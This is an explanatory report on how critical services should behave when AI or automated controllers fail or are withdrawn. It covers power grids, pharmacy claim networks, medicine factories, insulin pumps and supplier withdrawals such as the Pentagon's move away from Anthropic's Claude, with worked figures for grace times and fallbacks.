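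Grid batteries would help with frequency, but a sudden rise in voltage is a local problem that needs equipment nearby. If data centres can't ride through a fault, the grid has to tolerate more load disconnecting at once with each new one built. Redesigning a finished building is expensive, so it makes sense to set strict rules for new sites and give existing ones more time to comply. But exempting existing sites permanently would leave the present risk in place.

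Under the draft, a data centre that failed to ride through a disturbance would have 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to submit a plan and another 180 to carry it out. If the danger were imminent, ERCOT could disconnect the site until its owner showed that the site complied.

Rules for the rest of the United States are less advanced. NERC's first standards for data centres passed their final ballot in October 2026 and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first phase was to cover connection requirements and data for computer models, and PJM expected minimum ride-through times to follow in 2027. A draft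 NERC paper recommends using the Texas rules as a baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

### AI as adviser and controller

Much of the AI in grid control rooms forecasts or advises. Operators use machine learning to predict demand, wind and sunshine, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI that reads reports of equipment outages. If one of these tools stops, staff can use the last forecast, a conventional model or the original reports. While a forecasting tool is down, they should also keep more generation in reserve, because the substitute forecasts will probably be less accurate.

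AI could also advise on which lines to switch to relieve an overload. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents do this on a simulated grid. On a real grid, conventional software would check each suggestion, usually by testing whether the grid could keep running after losing any single component. But the Iberian grid had passed that test on the morning of the blackout, according to Digital Substation. If rooftop solar systems are missing from the grid model that the AI and the checking software share, neither can account for them.

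Direct control is easier to introduce in batteries. Tesla's Autobidder software already trades power from grid batteries and operates them, using machine learning among other methods. A battery's inverter, which connects it to the grid, can have its own droop setting. This lets the inverter keep responding to frequency if the trading software stops, until the battery is full or empty. A 100 MW battery holding 100 MWh could supply full power for an hour.

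The default becomes more important when one company's AI controls many batteries. Suppose the AI is discharging 2,000 MW from batteries on the example grid when its cloud service fails. If every battery stops at once, the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz, as though two large power stations had disconnected. A bad command that switched them all from discharging to charging at the same rate would be a 4,000 MW change, with twice the effect. The operator would have to limit each company to 500 MW of batteries, or have the batteries' own controllers change their power more slowly, to keep the worst case to the 1,000 MW that the grid could lose in the first example.

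Such rate limits would also help when the AI is working normally. ENTSO-E's panel found that some Spanish plants changed their output so fast that it affected voltage much as switching equipment on or off would. AI traders that react to the same price at the same moment could cause similar jumps.

### A default for each layer

| Layer | Suitable role for AI | Default when the AI is lost |
|---|---|---|
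| Protective relays | Suggest settings for engineers to test | Relays keep their tested settings |
| Governors and voltage regulators | Adjust targets within fixed limits | Targets return to standard values, and local control continues |
| Automatic generation control | Decide how generators share a correction | A conventional program shares it in fixed proportions |
| Dispatch | Propose schedules | Staff continue with the last checked schedule and add reserve |
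| Batteries and flexible demand | Choose when to charge or use power | Power changes gradually to a preset level, and frequency response continues |

Relays act too quickly for any handover, so an AI should not be able to change their settings while the grid is running. Disconnecting is the right default for relays, provided their thresholds leave a margin above the voltages the grid normally reaches. Engineers have to check those thresholds across the whole region, because a setting that suits one solar plant or data centre may be dangerous if hundreds of others use it.

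Governors and voltage regulators must never depend on the AI, since they keep the grid stable while people or conventional software take over the slower layers. The grid can run without automatic generation control for minutes, or for an hour or more if there is enough spare capacity. People can handle dispatch for longer still, if the control room has enough trained staff and a telephone network that works without the grid. The grid will then cost more to run, mostly because staff have to keep more generators ready than the AI would have.

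## Medicine supply: pharmacy networks, factories and automatic insulin dosing

Medicines are easier to store than electricity, and a patient may have weeks of tablets at home. The steps in medicine supply differ in how long they can pause, from less than an afternoon to a month. An insurer can check later whether it owes a pharmacy money, and a factory can stop a production line while its warehouse is full, but an insulin pump that stops can put its user in hospital within a day.

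AI did not control the pharmacy network described below. In automatic insulin pumps, an algorithm does set doses without anyone approving them. But as far as the regulator's notices show, the faults described below were in ordinary software, sensors and pumps, not in a model trained on data.

### How long a patient can wait

A patient's grace time is how long the medicine at home will last plus the time a missed dose takes to cause serious harm. Someone who takes a statin for high cholesterol can probably miss a week without noticing. Someone with epilepsy may have a seizure after missing a day or two. Insulin pumps use fast-acting insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes has little left in the body a few hours after the pump stops.

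Suppose every patient collects a 30-day supply, the collection dates are spread evenly over the month, and pharmacies can't dispense anything for 15 days. If people keep a reserve of *s* days, the share who run out is (15 − *s*) ÷ 30.

| Reserve at home when the next supply is due | Share of patients who run out within 15 days |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5 days | 33% |
| 10 days | 17% |
| 15 days | None |

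Stock in a pharmacy or warehouse adds to this grace time only if staff can release it. Stock also doesn't help a patient who has received a wrong dose. Too much insulin can be dangerous within an hour or two, so safe dosing depends on catching errors quickly.

### The Change Healthcare outage

On 21 February 2024, Change Healthcare, the largest commercial prescription processor in the United States, disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack. The company belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth. Reuters' *What has UnitedHealth restored and what is next after major hack* (2024) describes it as a financial clearing house linked to pharmacy benefit managers, which manage drug coverage for insurers. When a patient hands in a prescription, the pharmacy sends a claim through a network like Change's. The benefit manager replies within seconds, stating whether the plan covers the medicine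 and how much the patient owes. The reply can also include a warning that the medicine interacts badly with one the patient got from another pharmacy.

The pharmacies still had medicines and staff, but many could not exchange the messages that normally preceded dispensing. The outage kept about 7,000 hospitals and pharmacies from filling prescriptions, according to Security Boulevard's *Change Healthcare Gets Pharmacy Systems Up After Ransomware Attack* (2024). AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that many pharmacies could not send insurance claims and that some told customers to wait for their medicine. Disconnecting was a reasonable way to contain the attack, but it moved some of the risk from computer networks to patients, much as NATS moved risk from aircraft to stranded passengers.

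Military pharmacies kept filling prescriptions offline, using written downtime procedures and manual safety checks, according to My Air Force Benefits' *Military Pharmacies Restored to Full Operations After Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024). UnitedHealth said that its own Optum Rx pharmacies sent out medicines by the date each patient needed them, a sensible order because it puts patients with the shortest grace time first. A pharmacy with a contract for a second claims network could also have switched to it, as long as that network did not send claims through Change.

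| Date in 2024 | Days since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 0 | Change disconnects its systems |
| 5 March | 13 | UnitedHealth reports that pharmacy claims could resume the next day |
| 7 March | 15 | Electronic prescribing and pharmacy claims work again |
| 13 March | 21 | More than 99% of the earlier claim volume is flowing |
| 23–24 March | 31–32 | Change's largest claims clearinghouses are due back |
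| 11 April | 50 | Military pharmacies announce a return to normal operations |

The estimate of 5 March comes from the *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Timeline* (2024) by NCPA, the association of American community pharmacists. For almost two weeks, therefore, pharmacists deciding whether to lend a patient three days' tablets or thirty had little idea how long the loan had to last. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported the 99% figure and the later return of the clearinghouses. UnitedHealth restored pharmacy services before most medical claims, which was the right order for patients because a hospital paid a month late may need a loan, but its patients have already been treated.

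### Dispensing first and checking payment later

A pharmacist has to check that a medicine is right for the patient and that somebody will pay for it, but only the first check has to happen before the patient leaves. During the outage, UnitedHealth suspended prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment, for most outpatient services in its Medicare Advantage plans, according to the American Hospital Association's bulletin *UnitedHealth Group Provides Updates on Response to Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024). The US health department asked all insurers to suspend such requirements and to make interim payments to affected providers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Change Healthcare cyberattack*.

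These measures covered medical care in general, and a small pharmacy would need more specific help. Suppose it fills 200 prescriptions a day, each for 30 days of a medicine that costs the pharmacy $50. If it dispenses everything without a confirmed claim for 15 days, it advances

200 × $50 × 15 = $150,000.

If insurers later reject 3% of the claims, the pharmacy loses $4,500. It could probably absorb that loss, but it may not have $150,000 to pay its wholesaler in the meantime. The main obstacle to dispensing first is therefore a shortage of cash, which an insurer can prevent by paying an advance based on the pharmacy's usual monthly claims.

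The pharmacy can also reduce the money it advances by handing out smaller quantities. If it gives each patient seven days' supply, it advances about $11.67 per prescription, but patients have to come back every week. Over the 15 days, it advances $56,000, almost two-thirds less than with full prescriptions. However, it fills 4,800 prescriptions instead of 3,000, which is 60% more work when staff are already doing other tasks by hand.

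Dispensing first has limits. One course of a cancer drug can cost more than a day's ordinary prescriptions, so a pharmacy would need the insurer's agreement by telephone. For opioids, the pharmacist needs to check whether the patient has recently received a supply elsewhere. A new prescription also carries more risk than a repeat one when the network's drug interaction warnings are unavailable, so the pharmacist has to ask what else the patient takes. For a repeat prescription, the pharmacy's own records show what it dispensed last month, and those records should be available offline.

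Medicine distribution should continue by default during an outage, with payment settled later. Insurers could make this much easier by promising in advance to pay for any repeat prescription that a pharmacy fills in good faith during an outage. Without that promise, each pharmacist has to decide whether to take the financial risk while a patient waits.

### AI that forecasts and orders stock

Pharmacies and wholesalers can use machine learning to forecast demand and order medicines. If the forecasting stops, pharmacies can still supply patients from stock that day. The grace time depends on how much stock the AI had maintained.

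Suppose a pharmacy uses 20 packs of a medicine a day. Its wholesaler delivers the day after an order, and staff would need three days to notice that the AI had stopped ordering and take over. The pharmacy then needs at least

20 × (3 + 1) = 80 packs

to avoid running out. An AI that forecasts demand accurately might save money by holding only 40. The pharmacy would run out after two days and have none for the next two. An alarm that told staff within a day that no order had gone out would make 40 packs just enough. The fallback itself can be very simple: order more whenever stock falls below a fixed level. Staff should set that level, and the AI should not be able to lower it, just as a water utility should fix a minimum tank level.

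An AI that orders too much can do more harm than one that stops. If it wrongly doubled the orders of 500 such pharmacies, they would take an extra 10,000 packs a day from the wholesaler and use up a reserve of 50,000 in five days. Pharmacies outside the chain would run short while those in it had full storerooms. Capping each order at, say, one and a half times the usual quantity would halve the extra demand. The wholesaler also needs an alarm on total orders, because each order may look reasonable by itself.

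When a pharmacy stores medicines in a dispensing robot, staff need a door they can open if the machine stops and a list of each shelf's contents that they can read without the machine's computer.

### Factories and Annex 11

A factory can usually stop a production line without hurting anyone. If the warehouse holds 60 days' supply, the factory has 60 days to repair the line, make a new batch, test it and release it. Running the line slowly instead of stopping it extends that time. Suppose the AI that inspects vials for cracks and particles fails, and human inspectors can check only a quarter of the usual output. The stock then has to supply the other three-quarters of demand, so it lasts 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 days.

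Some equipment has to keep running even when production stops, such as a freeze-dryer full of vaccine or a tank of growing cells, which need oxygen and a steady temperature. Local controllers should maintain the conditions inside this equipment without the AI, as they maintain the water temperature in a data centre's chillers.

Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems in medicine factories. The guide interprets binding legislation. The current version of the annex dates from 2011 and does not mention AI, but its requirements apply to AI as they do to other software, according to TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11*, a vendor's explanation. If a system supports a critical process, the annex calls for a way to continue that process after a breakdown, such as a manual or alternative system. The time it takes to bring the alternative into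 use should reflect the risk, and the manufacturer should document and test the arrangement.

Much as in the grace-time test, a manufacturer that names human inspectors as its fallback has to know how soon they can start, which could be days for the vial line. The manufacturer also has to test the inspectors, because people who have not inspected vials for two years may miss cracks that the AI would have caught.

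### Annex 22 and AI in critical steps

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its partners drafted a new Annex 22 on AI and opened it to public comment from July to October 2025. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, under the draft manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, such as generative AI and large language models, in critical applications.

The restriction exists because manufacturers test equipment before using it and rely on the results afterwards. An adaptive model keeps changing as it receives new data, so last year's test was run on a different model from the one now in use. A probabilistic model can give different outputs for the same input, so a correct output during testing doesn't guarantee a correct one later. A model that stays fixed after training and always gives the same output for the same input avoids both problems, although it can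 still be wrong about a kind of defect that was missing from its training data.

During the consultation, companies and other stakeholders supported allowing generative AI in manufacturing. The EMA responded by reassessing the restriction and scheduling a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because a language model that drafts a report on a faulty batch, for a qualified person to check against the original measurements, is less dangerous than one that releases the batch. But the person has to read the measurements, and someone who has approved 200 good drafts may not check the next one carefully.

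Annex 22 was still a draft in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). The software vendor Scilife reports that the EMA's inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year but had not announced when it would take effect. The inspectors are also revising Annex 11 and had about 2,900 comments on it to review, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until they finish.

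In medicine manufacturing, stopping and holding the product is usually the right default. If an AI that helps decide whether to release batches fails, the batches can stay in the warehouse until a person reviews them. If an AI gives an uncertain result for a single vial, staff can set that vial aside and keep the line moving. This default is harder to justify when the factory is the only source of a medicine and stock is low. The manufacturer then needs enough trained inspectors to keep some production going, and must train them before the AI fails.

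### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

An automatic insulin system consists of a glucose sensor worn on the skin, an algorithm and a pump. The pump delivers a small continuous flow of insulin, called the basal rate, and larger single doses called boluses. The algorithm adjusts the flow as glucose rises or falls. According to a comparison by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, the Omnipod 5 algorithm predicts glucose an hour ahead, adjusts the flow every five minutes and can raise it to four times its usual level.

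Two widely used American systems respond similarly when the sensor stops sending readings. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* describes the first, and a regulatory summary published by the consultancy Innolitics the second.

| Time without readings | Tandem pumps with Control-IQ | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | The algorithm keeps working | The algorithm keeps working |
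| Longer than 20 minutes | The pump delivers the programmed basal rate, up to 3 units an hour | The pump delivers no more than the programmed basal rate |
| Readings return | The algorithm takes over again | The algorithm takes over again after a valid reading |

This is degraded operation, and an example with invented figures shows why the designers chose it. Suppose a user has a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). After a large meal, the algorithm raises the flow to 4 units an hour, and then the sensor fails. If the flow stays at that level for 20 minutes, the user receives one unit more than the basal rate would supply, which lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If it stayed there for four hours while the user slept, the extra 12 units could kill. Stopping insulin altogether would also be dangerous, because after several hours without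 it, acids can build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can be fatal.

The basal rate is a compromise between these dangers, and it can still be wrong. Suppose the same user has been running, glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling, and the algorithm has cut the flow to zero. If the sensor fails and the pump returns to 1 unit an hour, it will deliver two units in the next two hours, and glucose could fall by 80 mg/dL more than it would have with the pump off. Omnipod's rule allows the pump to deliver less than the programmed rate, which could reduce this risk. Neither fallback covers the next meal, because the user has to calculate and request that dose. The basal rate is therefore a safe state for a few hours at most unless somebody checks glucose with a finger-prick meter.

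The programmed rate may also be out of date. Each time the user changes the pump, Omnipod 5 recalculates the algorithm's starting rate from recent insulin use, but the programmed rate stays as the user or doctor left it. A teenager who has grown for a year while using the algorithm might fall back on a rate that suited a smaller child. A clinic could prevent this by comparing the two rates at every appointment.

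### When the sensor is wrong

The 20-minute limit gives no protection against a sensor that keeps sending false readings. On 24 November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show glucose as lower than it was. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. According to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, written when the count of injuries was just over 700, about 3 million sensors were affected and none of the deaths known by then had occurred in the United States.

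The FDA's notice describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating more carbohydrate or skipping insulin because of a falsely low reading. It does not give the number of users who had automatic pumps. But these sensors can connect to such pumps, and an algorithm that received the same false reading would also reduce the insulin. The user would have less reason to notice the error because they would not be making the decision.

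Falsely high readings are dangerous too, because they might lead to too much insulin and severe low blood sugar. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors that could give such readings. Two people had reported injuries, according to the American College of Physicians (2024). Treating every doubtful reading as too high, or every one as too low, therefore can't make a dosing algorithm safe.

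Abbott advised users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms. The meter provides an independent measurement, which waterworks and server halls also need, but symptoms are an unreliable signal for when to use it, especially at night. A routine check once or twice a day would catch a persistent fault earlier, but would require some of the finger-pricks that people bought the sensor to avoid.

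### Pumps that stop needlessly

In November 2026, the FDA announced that Tandem was recalling certain Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted the pump. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The pumps stopped when they detected a fault, as a fail-safe machine should, but stopping was not a safe state for users who needed the insulin.

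Stopping the pump for a real blockage makes sense because the insulin is not reaching the body anyway, and the pressure building up in the tube may deliver a sudden dose if the blockage clears. A better design might take a second measurement before stopping and restart by itself if the pressure returned to normal. But the designer has to weigh avoiding false alarms against the chance of missing a real blockage, which is the same trade-off as between one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two voting.

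The injuries also show how much the design relies on the user. If an alarm sounds at 2 am and the user sleeps until 7, handover takes five hours. An alarm that grows louder and then calls a relative could cut that to minutes. For some faults, the user also needs a fallback outside the pump. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, about Mobi pumps that could wrongly detect a failed motor, tells affected users to switch to a backup method of delivering insulin. The backup is usually a pen or a syringe, and it only works if the user carries one and remembers the doses.

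### What regulators require when the connection fails

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets conditions, called special controls, for automatic insulin algorithms that connect to separate sensors and pumps. Manufacturers must show that therapy stays safe when communication "is interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". They must test what happens if a pump malfunctions or a tube blocks during the interruption. The algorithm must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, and it must record its commands, alarms and lost connections.

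The rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the manufacturer, so a 20-minute limit is a design choice. Its mention of re-established communication is especially useful because a returning connection can be as dangerous as a lost one. In February 2025, Tandem began a recall over software that misjudged the glucose trend if a reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in the data. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85 Mobi pumps. Tandem telephoned the customers and told them to turn off the algorithm and let the pump follow its programmed profile, a fallback that was already in the device and that they could start immediately.

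Manual doses create another hazard when automatic dosing resumes. Suppose a user's glucose is 280 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin still lowers it by 40. While the sensor is down, the user injects the correct four units with a pen. An hour later the sensor returns and shows 240, because most of the injected insulin has yet to act. With no record of the injection, a simple algorithm would calculate a dose of three more units. If the pump delivered only two of them, glucose would fall toward 40 mg/dL, a dangerously low level. The FDA's 2023 guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* therefore recommends that, before automatic control resumes, a device ask the user about any treatment given by hand.

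That guidance covers machines that adjust a treatment using measurements from the patient's body, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It refers to an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, for much of the detail. That standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), defines the fallback mode as the state the system enters when its controller "stops operating due to detection of a fault". Under this definition, the fallback can either stop treatment or continue it at a preset level, so a device with a fallback mode isn't necessarily fail-operational. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate. It also recommends that designers allow for the user's reaction time and test whether users can respond as intended.

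According to the guidance, an automatic controller can hold a patient's measurements steady by giving more and more treatment, so the usual alarm never sounds and staff do not notice that the patient is getting worse. When the controller reaches its limit or fails, staff take over a patient in much worse condition than the screen suggested. An insulin pump could likewise keep glucose normal for a while by steadily raising the dose as an infection developed, so it needs an alarm for unusual doses as well as unusual glucose readings. Automatic controllers well outside medicine can hide a worsening problem in the same way.

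The IEC standard applies to neural networks as well as simpler controllers, and includes a warning that classical methods of checking software can be insufficient for this kind of machine. A working group has drafted a second edition, according to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*. In its guidance, the FDA gives little specific advice on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the patients in the data represent the people who will use the device, and to discuss their test plans with the agency.

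If an automatic insulin system loses its algorithm or sensor, it should by default keep delivering insulin at a cautious preset rate and sound an alarm so that a person steps in before the next meal or within a few hours. A learned algorithm would need the same fallback, plus fixed dose limits that account for insulin already delivered but not yet active. Users also need practice, so a clinic could ask each of them to spend one day a year without the algorithm, with a glucose meter and insulin pen at hand, starting in the morning when someone else is awake.

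## When the AI is withdrawn: suppliers, governments and manual operation

Tandem's customers could turn off a faulty dosing algorithm because their insulin pumps could fall back on a preset profile. A utility may have no such fallback ready when a supplier or government withdraws an AI that still works, and may have to run without it for months. Neighbouring plants usually lend each other staff in an emergency, but they can't if they all lose the same AI on the same day and need the same people.

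The grace-time test decides whether the service gets through the first hours. After that, the operator has to last until a replacement is ready, which requires

notice + time the fallback can run ≥ time to replace the AI.

Suppose a replacement for the AI takes 180 days to choose, install and test. The fallback has to run the plant for 90 days if the operator gets 90 days' notice of the withdrawal, and for all 180 if it gets none. A crew that can run the plant by hand for two days could cover a crash, but couldn't cover a withdrawal in either case.

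### Nayara Energy, July 2025

A well-documented withdrawal in the energy industry involved office software rather than AI. On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara's refinery at Vadinar can process 400,000 barrels a day. The company has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, S&P Global reported. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara in response to the sanctions.

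Nayara's employees lost Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting program, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The company turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email. Nayara complained that Microsoft was also restricting Nayara's access to its own data and to products it had bought under "fully paid-up licences", in a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara claimed that it had received no notice or explanation, according to Dhanam's *Microsoft relents after Nayara Energy moves court over service block*.

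Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice of the case on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 am on Wednesday, before the hearing. Rediff (2025), which also publishes news, dates the suspension to the same Monday. That would mean it lasted about two days, but Nayara needed time to prepare its petition, so the suspension may have begun earlier.

The refinery kept running at a reduced rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions therefore disrupted both Nayara's shipping and its office software within days of each other. A utility that plans for losing its AI supplier should assume that the same event may also interrupt its supply of chemicals or spare parts.

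If Nayara had rented an AI controller from a supplier that interpreted the sanctions as Microsoft did, it would probably have lost that too. A company can find another email provider in a day, but it can't replace a refinery's controller that quickly. The court case brought a quick result, but even two days is far longer than the hour or so that Richmond's smaller chlorine basin would allow.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

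Under a July 2025 contract with the US Defense Department, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude became the first frontier AI model approved for classified government networks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department later asked Anthropic to waive the contract's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

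The six months ended on 27 August. Two weeks later, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026). The change therefore took about seven months.

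Claude had helped to analyse intelligence in Maven, a military data system run by the software company Palantir. Palantir's technology chief said replacing Claude had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since Michael said the Maven work had moved months before the rest. Because Claude was analysing data, its replacement did not need the tests that a utility would have to run before letting a new AI control pumps or breakers. A utility whose AI is equally embedded should therefore expect to need more than seven months.

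Court rulings made planning harder. In late August, a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). About four weeks later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The Pentagon had used two different laws, so there were separate cases. A contractor that stopped looking for a replacement after the first ruling would have lost a month. An operator in this position should keep preparing the replacement until the litigation ends.

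### Chinese models and the time it takes to replace an AI

A supplier cannot remotely switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own servers, but a government can still ban it. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

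According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost billions. But the foreword says this about deeply embedded foreign technology, with Huawei as the example. It says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take an estimated six months, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

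Industrial control systems take longer to replace. In 2026 the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked industrial security staff what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared the next day because of sanctions, bankruptcy or a catastrophic breach. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 10% said they could operate indefinitely, while 58% expected to be shut down or unable to operate within a year. The question covered automation vendors in general, but an AI that sets pumps and valves through the plant's control system could be just as hard to replace.

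| What has to be replaced | Time needed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | About 7 months | Observed |
| One embedded Chinese model at DoorDash | 6 months | Company's estimate |
| Main automation vendor at an industrial site | 1–3 years (42% of respondents); 3–5 years (28%) | Survey answers |

Another 6% of the respondents said they could not change vendors without rebuilding the facility.

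Developers can adapt open-weight models, rename them and build them into other products, so a water company could be running a Chinese model and not find out until a ban took effect. The company should ask each vendor which model its product is based on and write the answer into the contract.

### CI Fortify

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, a programme that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run their vital systems in isolation. CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their vendors, internet and telecommunications will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it wants them to be able to operate safely this way "for weeks to months". ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical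 infrastructure* includes cloud platforms among the services they should be able to do without.

CISA designed the programme for cyberattacks, but a plant that can run for months without its vendors can also cope if a vendor withdraws. In July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with partners including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which published it. The guidance does not mention AI, but the table applies its six steps to an AI controller.

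| Step | AI hosted elsewhere | AI held on site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify vital systems | Cannot be one of them, because isolation cuts it off | Can be one, together with its servers, power and cooling |
| 2. Identify critical customers and set a delivery target | The plant must meet the target without the AI | The plant should also meet it without the AI, in case a government bans the model |
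| 3. Group systems by criticality and trust | Belongs outside the trusted group | Belongs in its own zone, apart from the fallback controller |
| 4. Map connections | Sensor data going out and commands coming in | Licence checks, updates and remote support |
| 5. Build separation and isolation points | One point where staff can cut the link | No outside login, clock or storage |
| 6. Write and test an isolation plan | Hand over before cutting the link | Run the AI in isolation, then turn it off as well |

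The guidance defines vital systems as the minimum set needed to deliver the service. If engineers find that a plant can't do without a remote AI, they have to bring the AI on site or build a fallback. The delivery target determines how good that fallback must be. Suppose a waterworks normally supplies 60 million gallons a day, and its hospitals, fire hydrants and households need 35 million when the city restricts other uses. A fallback that can treat 40 million gallons a day would be adequate, even though it couldn't meet normal demand.

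Mapping connections can show that an on-site AI still depends on its supplier. *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience*, by Crowell & Moring, advises operators to look for recovery procedures that need a licensing server. An AI that must renew its licence online every 30 days would stop within 30 days of isolation, and a supplier could withdraw it by refusing the renewal. The operator needs a licence that works offline and never expires, or at least lasts longer than it would take to replace the AI.

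Physical separation means the vital systems share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A plant can have separate cables and still fail when isolated if its computers rely on the office network to check passwords or the time. The guidance also describes data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. An operator could use one to send readings to a remote AI without letting the AI send commands back. Staff would then read the AI's advice on an office computer and enter the set points themselves, as Google's staff did in 2016.

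The guidance illustrates the sixth step with a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five stages. The company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises. The third stage cuts all links between operational technology and other networks, and the fourth and fifth cut links to other operational technology until the vital systems are completely isolated. A cloud-hosted AI would lose its connection in the third stage at the latest, so staff should complete the handover during the second. The guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the plan.

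An isolated on-site AI would miss security updates, and its supplier could not retrain it if the river or the demand for power changed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, pointed out that attackers often get in well before anyone disconnects. If they have altered the on-site AI by then, isolating the plant leaves the altered AI in control. Hosting the AI on site gives an operator more time when the link or supplier fails, but the plant still needs a fallback that does not use that AI.

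### Manual operation beyond 48 hours

Many operators would name their own staff as the fallback. Yet only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey said their critical processes were fully capable of sustaining safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without a central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

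Security executives were much more confident than practitioners. SANS asked them separately what would happen if attackers fully compromised their company's office IT. Of those who answered, 62% expected production to continue for a time under manual control, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and none expected a halt. This scenario is less severe than the one given to practitioners, because the control systems might survive, and SANS does not say how many executives answered. Despite their confidence, only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and only 58% of the emergency exercises they described required plant managers and front-line operators to take part.

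The 15% figure is self-reported and comes from a survey sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The survey question also describes a worse loss than the withdrawal of an AI, because a plant that loses only its AI may keep its conventional control system. The figure is most relevant to a plant that has removed its conventional automation or let it fall out of use.

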